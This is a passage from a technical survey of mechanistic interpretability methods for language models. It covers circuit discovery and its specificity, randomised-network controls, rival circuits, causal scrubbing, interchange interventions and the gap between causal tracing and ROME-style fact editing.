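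The experiments covered five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with averaged gradients) and RelP, selected the top 10% of units. A task's circuit consists of the units selected for at least half of its prompts. "Reuse" in the table is the share of the units selected for one prompt that belong to the task's circuit.

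| Units | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and layers recur from prompt to prompt, and removing most of them harms performance more than removing randomly chosen components. But removing another task's circuit does about as much harm as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits are on average much more specific to their task, but they contain only a small fraction of the neurons that matter for any one prompt. One exception was the neuron circuit for indirect objects, whose removal left accuracy on that task unchanged. In one model, features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons.

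The circuits of heads and layers are unspecific largely because they overlap. Under EAP-IG, circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index (the number of units they share divided by the number in either) of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits included the same 14 MLP layers and three heads, one of which attends mainly to the marker at the start of the text. Some of these components may be needed for the model to work at all, whatever the task. Li and Subramani point out that a model may also reuse an operation, such as looking up an earlier word, in many tasks. Either explanation would produce a small gap, but in the second case the low specificity would reflect how the model works rather than a fault in the method.

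Severe damage can also make the gap small. If removing either circuit reduces accuracy to zero, the gap is zero however different the circuits are. Removing only the components that two circuits do not share avoids this problem. The components exclusive to the addition circuit were quite specific, since removing them reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more. Severe damage therefore can't fully explain the small gaps.

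The two methods also produced different circuits for the same task. These circuits had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, less than half the index between the circuits that EAP-IG alone produced for two different tasks.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to follow the emotions in the pictures. It had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, a thousand tests on pure noise produce about 50 "significant" results.

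*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, many summaries of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations but not the probe's success, because even a network that has learned nothing produces different activations for different words, such as "wonderful" and "terrible".

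The paper therefore recommends running the whole analysis on randomised versions of the network. If *T* is the result for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness, and *T*₁ to *T*_B are the results for *B* randomised versions, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of randomised results at least as high as *T*) / (*B* + 1).

Twenty randomised versions are enough to pass the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained network, because the p-value is then the smallest possible, 1/21, or about 0.048.

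Probes for sentiment did well compared with guessing on every layer of trained BERT, but no layer was significantly better than 100 randomised versions of the network. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. A third test used Pythia-160M to predict the coordinates of named places, and its randomised versions kept the trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while trained layers raised it slightly and were clearly ahead by the final layers.

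A failure in this test means that the experiment found no evidence that training made information about sentiment easier to read from BERT's activations, though the activations may still contain it. What the test measures also depends on the kind of randomisation. Keeping the embeddings isolates what the later layers add, while shuffling the labels tests only whether the probe has found any relationship at all. Earlier researchers used similar controls when they tested saliency maps and sparse autoencoders by randomising the network's weights.

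*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar, and it is. Any trained network that can do the task will usually clear it, whether or not the explanation is correct.<!-- -->

### Several perfect explanations of one network

More data and better controls don't help if several incompatible explanations fit all the evidence equally well. Statisticians call a question identifiable if the evidence could in principle single out one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the earlier OR network, in which nodes A and B both copy the input *X*, to show how circuit discovery can fail this condition.

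Suppose a researcher accepts any circuit that gives the right output when every node outside it is set to 0. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit discards {A, B}, the only circuit that describes the whole network, and leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. No general rule can break the tie, because the two nodes are interchangeable.

Interventions on a single node distinguish the three candidate circuits. The table shows the real network's output when an experimenter sets A to a fixed value, and the output that each circuit predicts.

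| A set to | Real network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *X* | 0 | *X* | *X* |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | *X* | 1 |

Only {A, B} is right in both rows. The first row is the ordinary ablation of A. It gives A an importance of zero, but it also rules out {A} as a complete explanation, because {A} predicts an output of 0. Adding interventions can only reduce the number of exact explanations. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, and the paper advises reporting all the remaining explanations instead of picking one.

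Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many candidate explanations passed their tests in networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could compute "at least one input is 1, and not both", or it could check for each of the two input combinations that contain exactly one 1 and output 1 if it finds either.

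In one study, researchers tried deleting every possible selection of neurons and connections from a network and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. There were 535.8 per circuit on average and 45,543 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could hold the intermediate results. A match had to predict the output perfectly whenever they swapped in activations from another input. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

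The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons.

These counts exaggerate the number of distinct mechanisms. A perfect circuit with one useless connection added counts as another perfect circuit, and XOR has only four input combinations on which a wrong explanation could fail. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones also had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers, but those layers were again tiny. The 159 matches are more troubling than the raw counts, because two different algorithms passed a demanding causal test in the same network. This matters to anyone who claims to have found *the* algorithm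 the network uses, though Méloux and colleagues note that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

### Rival circuits in GPT-2

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can search for a second circuit that differs from the first. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-2 small. Their search trains a mask that switches each of the model's connections on or off, and the connections left on form the circuit. The search rewards circuits that give correct answers and use few connections, and it also rewards failure of the model when it runs on only the connections outside the circuit. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections.

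For indirect object identification, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test sentence. The two circuits shared 96 connections, 4.1% of all the connections found in either one. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits with accuracies above 91% overlapped by 5 to 11%.

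Chen and colleagues' own figures give reasons to doubt their conclusion that the model contains several distinct mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal use. Without the first circuit's connections, the rest of the model was right only 46% of the time, about as good as guessing, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. A second mechanism that worked independently in the normal model should have kept working without the first. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

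The shared connections seem important. The circuits shared 96 connections despite the penalty on overlap, about twice the 46 or so expected from random circuits of the same sizes. Over 20 searches, 11 connections appeared in every circuit, which would practically never happen by chance. Those 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy.

Chen and colleagues reduced these 11 connections to three that were still 86.7% accurate. They run from the word embeddings to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of one late attention head, and from that head to the output. When the researchers excluded these three, the search found no circuit for the whole task that was more than 80% accurate. It succeeded only after they split the sentences by the order of the names. But the right answer is always the first name in one half and always the second in the other, so a circuit could succeed on either half by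 copying the name in a fixed position.

The circuit of three connections may not reflect how the model normally works. Nothing feeds into the head's queries or keys, so it cannot choose where to attend and presumably attends equally to every earlier word. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the logit of names it attends to. In the sentence about Mary and John, "Mary" occurs twice, so the head would lower "Mary" more than "John" and the circuit would answer correctly. If this explanation is right, the circuit in effect counts names, whereas in the full model the head attends to particular ones.<!-- -->

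A stricter target also made circuits more alike. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits selected only for choosing the right name with circuits selected for matching the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Both kinds were right on at least about 97% of sentences. Across repeated searches, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6% under the first target and 34% under the second. Part of the variation between circuits therefore comes from how little the first target requires.

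Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found rival circuits in Mamba-2, a language model that keeps a running summary of the text instead of attending to earlier words. They selected 254 heads that respond specifically to the start of a text. Removing these heads harmed the next few predictions far more than removing random sets of the same size, drawn 30 times. But removing a second set, which included only 13 of the 254, did at least as much harm. The first set is therefore not the only important one, though the result doesn't establish that either set could do the job alone, because removing either of two successive steps in a single mechanism would have the same effect.

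### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Two circuits can consist of different connections and still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that this usually happens when only the inputs to the search change. Their task was to continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict "D". They ran the search on sequences of rare words, common words, words from two frequency bands in between, and a natural mixture. Three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

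Every circuit beat 100 random circuits of the same size, which gives a p-value of 1/101 by the formula above. This is a weak test, since random connections rarely form a path through the model. Comparing circuits from repeated searches is more informative. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 between two circuits for the same frequency band and 0.366 between two circuits for different bands, so most of the difference between circuits for different bands also appears when the search is repeated for the same band.

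Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the connections shared by all five conditions and added those found for only one band. If the added connections performed a computation specific to that band, they should mainly help there. They measured

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other bands / gain on the band itself.

In the largest model, the gains were 73.3 and 75.6 percentage points, giving a transfer efficiency of 97%, compared with 81% in the smallest model. In all but the smallest model, the connections that occurred in at least three of the five conditions nearly matched the full circuits.

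Small transformers were trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised pair after another, to show that the tests could detect a real difference. Ablations confirmed that copying and recall used different components, and the tests found two distinct circuits. A smaller experiment on verb agreement gave the same result as the copying task.

They also warn that the usual way of testing circuits can hide such differences. If a circuit includes one connection from a head, many researchers leave all of that head's outputs intact. Doing this raised the accuracy of the shared connections by up to 85 percentage points.

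There is good evidence that copying uses a single mechanism, but it comes from varying how common the words are, which is a mild change. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) varied features such as grammar and subject matter within a task, and tested each variant's circuit on the other variants. Both circuits worked on both variants in only 43 of 136 pairs. The paper concludes that one task can involve several mechanisms, which a search over all its prompts would merge into one circuit.

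### How far conclusions depend on the analyst

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two competent researchers would reach the same conclusion about the same model, because the European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk systems work. He searched for circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of published settings, including the search objective, the ablation, the measure of success and the choice of prompts. He then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement of its size and whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers.

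Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit that met the required score. Two randomly chosen combinations from this group led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the behaviour is in many components of the early layers. The second most common (28.5%) was that it is in a few components of the late layers.

Much of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes, from 10 connections to 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. The circuits found by the searches therefore disagreed less often than chance would predict, but conclusions about which layers are responsible still depended heavily on the settings.

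Mahale also argues that such circuits are not versions of one mechanism, because they would then be expected to succeed and fail on the same sentences. Pairs of circuits agreed on an average of 60% of sentences, about as often as circuits with these accuracies would agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

Circuits that are usually right will often agree by chance, which could explain one result in Bayat Makou and colleagues' study. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples, but the individual circuits were right on about 88–96%. Two unrelated circuits that are each right 88% of the time would agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of examples, and at 96% they would agree on 92%. The observed agreement is therefore no evidence of a shared mechanism. The transfer of connections between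 bands is much better evidence.

The low kappa doesn't establish different mechanisms either. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest were right about 51% of the time, so they hardly performed the task. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for large circuits with accuracies of up to 95%, which is stronger evidence. But a circuit's errors may come from the connections it leaves out, so two incomplete copies of the same mechanism could fail on different sentences because they lack different connections.

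All three studies find that a circuit search does not return a unique list of connections. They disagree about what a second list means because each judges by a different standard whether two mechanisms are the same. Chen and colleagues compare the connections, Bayat Makou and colleagues test whether connections found under one condition help under another, and Mahale compares the errors. Two circuits are the same mechanism only if their components perform matching operations, and none of these methods shows which operations the components perform.

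## Testing what a part does

To establish what a component does, a researcher has to propose an operation precisely enough that an experiment could contradict it. "This head handles names" is compatible with almost any result, but "this head copies whichever name it attends to" can be tested. If an experimenter redirects the head's attention from "John" to "Mary", the logit of "Mary" should rise, the logit of "John" should fall, and the logits of unrelated words should hardly change. If the head instead promotes whichever name occurs only once, regardless of where it attends, redirecting its attention should make no difference. Ablating the head wouldn't distinguish these hypotheses, because it would lower the logit difference under both.

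Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that distinguished between rival explanations of how the brain sustains activity. While a mouse waits to make a movement, a motor region on each side of its brain shows activity that predicts the movement. Each side might sustain this activity independently, the two might sustain it redundantly, or each might depend on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity changed but recovered quickly afterwards. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Hu and colleagues conclude that either side can sustain the activity and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown that its recovery depended on the other.

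### An attention head that suppresses copying

In the indirect object circuit, Wang and colleagues found a few "negative" heads that lower the logit of the right name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, set out to explain what one of them does on ordinary web text. The head is L10H7, in the eleventh of GPT-2 small's twelve layers (the label counts from zero). They propose that it works in three steps:

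1. Earlier components predict that a word already in the text will come next. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of the predicted word.
3. It lowers that word's logit, which makes other words, such as "war", more probable.

McDougall and colleagues first checked whether the head behaves like this on the 5% of tokens where it helped the model's predictions most. In 80% of the cases they sampled, a word from the text was among the model's ten strongest predictions just before the head, among the two words the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits it lowered most.

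They then looked for the same operation in the weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they used the matrices that determine what the head adds to the stream to calculate how the logits would change if the head attended only to that token. In 84.7% of cases, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed. On real text, this was true of 78.2% of the tokens that received at least a tenth of the head's attention.

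They also tested the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys. For each token, they used the vector that the final matrix uses to score that token as the query. This simulates a model predicting that token. For 95.7% of tokens, the best-matching key was the token's own.

This match has another possible explanation. The head might attend to earlier copies of the *current* word, as duplicate token heads do, instead of the *predicted* one. The two are easy to confuse because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. To test this explanation, McDougall and colleagues replaced the query with a vector representing the current token. L10H7 then matched tokens to themselves much less reliably, while a duplicate token head matched them better with this kind of query.

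### Keeping only the proposed operation

McDougall and colleagues removed everything a head does except copy suppression, whereas an ordinary ablation removes all of it. At each position, the head adds together vectors from the available tokens. The researchers kept only the vectors from the 5% of those tokens that the model was predicting most strongly as the next token, and replaced the rest with averages. They also removed all of each vector they kept except the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from.

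If *D*_kept is the average KL divergence from the model's normal predictions after this partial ablation, and *D*_removed is the divergence after mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect, then

share preserved = 1 − *D*_kept / *D*_removed.

For example, divergences of 0.023 and 0.100 would give a share of 77%. The actual share was 76.9%. Restricting only which tokens the head could draw on preserved 95.2%, and restricting only what it could write preserved 81.1%. On the 1% of tokens where removing the head changed the predictions most, the full procedure preserved 88.1%.

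Three things limit what the figure of 76.9% shows. First, the same procedure preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, although it preserved the largest share for L10H7. Second, it left the head's attention weights on the retained tokens unchanged, so it did not test whether the model's predictions determine those weights. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the directions that represent predicted tokens, they preserved 25% of the effect, or 61% after adjustments such as grouping related words. Third, the result depends on the measure, and the original procedure preserved only 45% of the effect as measured by the absolute change in loss on each token.

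Some of the head's behaviour doesn't fit the simple description. It hardly suppresses function words such as "of" and "the". In 42% of the cases examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In nine tenths of these cases, the most suppressed token was a related one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The query also contains a component that is unrelated to the predicted token's direction but strongly affects where the head attends. McDougall and colleagues do not know what this component represents and can't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act.

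The account correctly predicts the result of a different experiment. Removing the name mover heads leaves less copying to suppress, so the negative heads should lower the right name's score less. They do, and the change in two negative heads accounts for 39% of the self-repair. Backup heads respond differently, by attending more to the name and copying it.

The evidence that L10H7 mainly suppresses copies is strong because it comes from the weights, ordinary text and interventions, and because it rules out a specific rival explanation. The copy-suppression explanation would be wrong if the head often had large effects on words that earlier components were not predicting. McDougall and colleagues examined which inputs drive the head's attention and found few signs of a separate cause. The evidence for any exact rule about when the head acts is much weaker.

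### Causal scrubbing

A hypothesis about several components also implies which of their activations are interchangeable. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turns this into a general test. The researcher states an algorithm, specifies which component performs each step, and then swaps activations between inputs in every way the algorithm permits.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and decides whether the first or the second is greater than 3. Someone proposes that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, a later component combines the two answers, and component C is irrelevant. When the input is (5, 0, 7), this permits three exchanges:

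- A's activation can come from a run on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
- B's activation can come from a run on (9, 2, 1), because neither 0 nor 2 is.
- C's activation can come from any input.

The network should still output "yes" after all three exchanges. But suppose A instead computes whether the first number is greater than 6. The network would then output "no" for (5, 0, 7), and inserting A's activation for 8 would change the output to "yes", which contradicts the proposal. The full method applies such exchanges recursively, so A's own inputs may also come from different runs.

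Redwood Research applied the test to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. It scored hypotheses on a scale where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is the loss with randomly shuffled labels. The hypothesis was that three heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that the string opens correctly and has equally many opening and closing parentheses, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The hypothesis scored 88% with a further claim about how the first two heads get their information, 84% with a claim about the third head instead, and 72% with both claims.

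The score fell because a more specific hypothesis allows more exchanges. A hypothesis with no claims would allow none and score 100%, so a score means little unless we also consider how specific the hypothesis is.

The test revealed more about induction heads, whose role researchers thought they understood. The simple account is that the head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35% of performance on text where induction is likely to help. When the researchers let the head compare three consecutive tokens and added some other pathways, the score rose to 86%. The simple account was correct but left out much of what the model uses.

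Scrubbing can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. If the numbers greater than 3 in the dataset were exactly the even ones, "greater than 3" and "even" would permit the same exchanges. Leaving out a component can also make a hypothesis look better than it is. In the indirect object task, negative heads work against the right answer, so scrubbing with a hypothesis that omits them scrambles their influence and may preserve performance merely by removing that opposition.

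One of the method's authors later wrote that they regretted thinking they knew how to interpret the scores. They could not say whether a score of 50% means an explanation is mostly right but missing some details, or basically wrong. They suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing only makes exchanges that should leave the behaviour unchanged, while an interchange intervention can also test an exchange that should change the answer in a particular way. The following example adapts a hand-built network from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025).

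The network receives four digits, each 0 or 1. It should answer "yes" if the two pairs, *x*₁*x*₂ and *x*₃*x*₄, are alike in whether their digits match. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. The network's first layer computes

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁),

which are both 0 exactly when the first pair matches, and computes *h*₃ and *h*₄ from the second pair in the same way. With *a* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *b* = *h*₃ + *h*₄, the later layers answer "yes" if |*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*) is at most 0.

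On (0, 0, 1, 1) both pairs match, so *a* and *b* are 0 and the output is "yes". On (0, 1, 1, 1) the first pair doesn't match. If we copy the result of the first check from this input into the algorithm's run on (0, 0, 1, 1), the results of the two checks differ and the algorithm outputs "no". To do the same in the network, we copy *h*₁ and *h*₂ from its run on (0, 1, 1, 1), where they are 0 and 1. This makes *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the expression equals 0.01 and the network also outputs "no".

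Suppose someone claims that *h*₁ alone stores the result of the first check. Copying only *h*₁ changes nothing here, because *h*₁ is 0 on both inputs, so the claim fails. If the other input had been (1, 0, 1, 1), *h*₁ would have been 1 and the claim would have passed. The test therefore needs enough pairs of inputs to include those on which a wrong claim fails.

If the network and the algorithm agree on every such exchange, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Formally, for every permitted intervention *i*,

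τ(network after *i*) = algorithm after ω(*i*),

where τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates interventions. The agreement is always relative to a translation. Geiger and colleagues give an example of a network that performs its task perfectly but fails the interchange test under one proposed alignment. That rules out the alignment, but another one might succeed. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that testing the wrong alignments can miss structure that is present.

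Allowing too many translations can also hide differences between circuits. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the same task, which stores the final answer and whether the first pair matches, but never stores whether the second pair matches. A suitable translation can work out that missing value from the two stored values, which turns this circuit into the first one. Whether the two circuits carry out the same algorithm therefore depends on which translations we allow.

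### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers allow every invertible translation, the interchange test becomes trivial. Any network then matches any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
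- In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough suitably ordered parts to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

These conditions are mild for a language model. The second matters most, because if an activation identifies its input, a flexible enough translation can function as a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activation, assign the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that input, and convert the result of an exchange into an activation that gives the required answer. The translation then performs the algorithm, so the network does not have to.

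Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations, using invertible neural networks. Their algorithm for indirect objects has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The translations reached 100% interchange accuracy in untrained Pythia models with random weights and 31 to 410 million parameters. They also succeeded in trained models that were too small to do the task.

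The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. In a small network for the equality task, accuracy stayed near 50% for one of three algorithms, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a translation with too little capacity. Accuracy was also low when they tested the indirect object translations on names that had not occurred in training. This supports the reply that a genuine match should generalise, and Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach the question of which translations to admit. But the translations did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so the value of a test on held-out data depends on how those data differ from the training data.

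Another reply is to allow only linear translations, as distributed alignment search does. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear translations reached near-perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, which is what one would hope to see from a sound test. Sutter and colleagues object that some information in networks is not linearly encoded, and that nobody has a principled rule for how flexible a translation should be. Running the same search on a network with random weights would at least show how much of the accuracy the translation can produce alone.

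Linear translations can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a normal English model with one extra neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. Nothing reads this neuron. Its value is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and a separate direction that controls the verb is −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". The activations for "the man" and "the woman" are then (−2, −1) and (2, −1). They differ by 4/√2 along the diagonal between the two directions, so patching "the man" with the value from "the woman" along that diagonal adds (2, 2) and gives (0, 1). The model now writes "are". The subject's gender appears to control the verb's number, although the model never uses gender for this.

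This resembles the illusion Makelov and colleagues described, except that the direction controlling the verb is active in normal use. In the example, the mistake is visible in ordinary text, because the unaltered model writes "is" after both subjects. A false account that agrees with the model's ordinary answers would be harder to detect. The paper reports that distributed alignment search, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, found such parasite features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. It concludes that passing an interchange test is necessary for a faithful account but not sufficient. Changing each of the combined directions separately, or tracing which components write the variable and which read it, could provide more evidence.

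### Locating a fact and editing it

Many researchers test a claim about where a model stores something by changing that part of the model. If a layer stores the location of the Eiffel Tower, changing its weights should change the model's answer about where the tower is, and an edit there should work better than one elsewhere. Hase and colleagues used causal tracing to locate facts and tested whether edits worked better at those locations.

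Causal tracing is the form of denoising that Li and Janson modified, in which the experimenter adds random noise to the subject of a prompt and then restores a few layers. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise on "Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The effect of restoring a few neighbouring layers at one token position is

tracing effect = (*p*_restored − *p*_noised) / (*p*_intact − *p*_noised).

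If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.47, their effect would be about one half. Earlier work had found the largest average effects in early and middle MLP layers, and used this to decide where to edit. The editing method ROME changes one output matrix *W* of an MLP layer to

*W* + (*v* − *Wk*) *u*ᵀ, where *uᵀk* = 1.

Here *k* is the layer's internal activation for the subject, *v* is an output chosen to produce the new fact, and *u* is chosen to limit the effect on other subjects. Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*) = *v*.

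In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. They edited each fact separately at each of nine layers and traced it at the same layers, restoring five MLP layers at a time. They scored each edit by dividing the increase in the false answer's probability by the largest increase possible. For example, raising the probability from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or 99%.

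If tracing shows where to edit, facts with a large tracing effect at a layer should be easier to change there. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all layers, they compared how much of the variation in edit success different predictors explained:

| Predictor | Variation explained (*R*²) |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
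| Which layer was edited | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.948 |

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. A large part of the 0.947 may reflect its failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when the edit had to restore the right answer to a noised prompt, which is almost what tracing does. Another model, another dataset and another way of locating facts gave similar results.

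### Whether the tracing was wrong

One possible explanation is that causal tracing does not reliably locate facts. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) found in *KnowledgeDebugger* that rephrasing a prompt can change the result. In GPT-2 XL, three ways of asking for the Eiffel Tower's city traced to layers 16, 12 and 20, and two prompts about the Space Needle traced to layers 18 and 14. If a single layer stored the fact, rewording the prompt should not change which layer the method finds. These are only a few hand-picked cases, and the results tended to fall in the same region of the model, so they are stronger evidence against locating a fact in one layer than against locating it in a range of layers. Li and Janson's finding that a trained constant gives different results from random noise is another reason to distrust the exact layer.

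Hase and colleagues prefer the explanation that tracing shows which activations carry the information while the model recalls a fact, whereas editing shows where a change in the weights would produce a different answer. The two methods can identify different layers because every layer adds to the same stream. If layers 15 to 18 together add 3 to the logit of "Paris", an edit to layer 6 that eventually adds 10 to the logit of "Rome" will change the answer to "Rome", even if layer 6 had nothing to do with the original fact.

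Benz and colleagues report a case that fits this explanation. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL's top prediction for Elon Musk's birthplace became "South" at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the model's answer to Germany, "Germany" was already the top prediction at layer 24. The edit seems to have added a new route to an answer instead of changing what the old route retrieved.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with edits across the layers of two language models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the tracing effect and edit success had a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had declined. Two other ways of locating the fact agreed closely with tracing in both models, so an error peculiar to tracing is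 unlikely to explain the mismatch in Dream. The high correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because they asked whether differences between individual facts predict where each is easiest to edit.

The second explanation therefore accounts for more of the evidence, although tracing also seems unreliable at identifying the exact layer. Tracing could still help in choosing which token to edit at. Hase and colleagues credit it with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Locating facts more finely may also improve editing. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons and reports more successful edits, with fewer effects on unrelated facts, than methods that choose a layer by causal tracing. But the methods also differ in how they change the weights, so better edits don't prove that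 the neurons stored the facts.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at each location to test whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. In one case where successful edits seemed to show a behaviour's location, the best edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. Anyone who offers a successful edit as evidence of a component's role should therefore make equally well-optimised edits elsewhere. If those work too, the original edit is poor evidence of that role.
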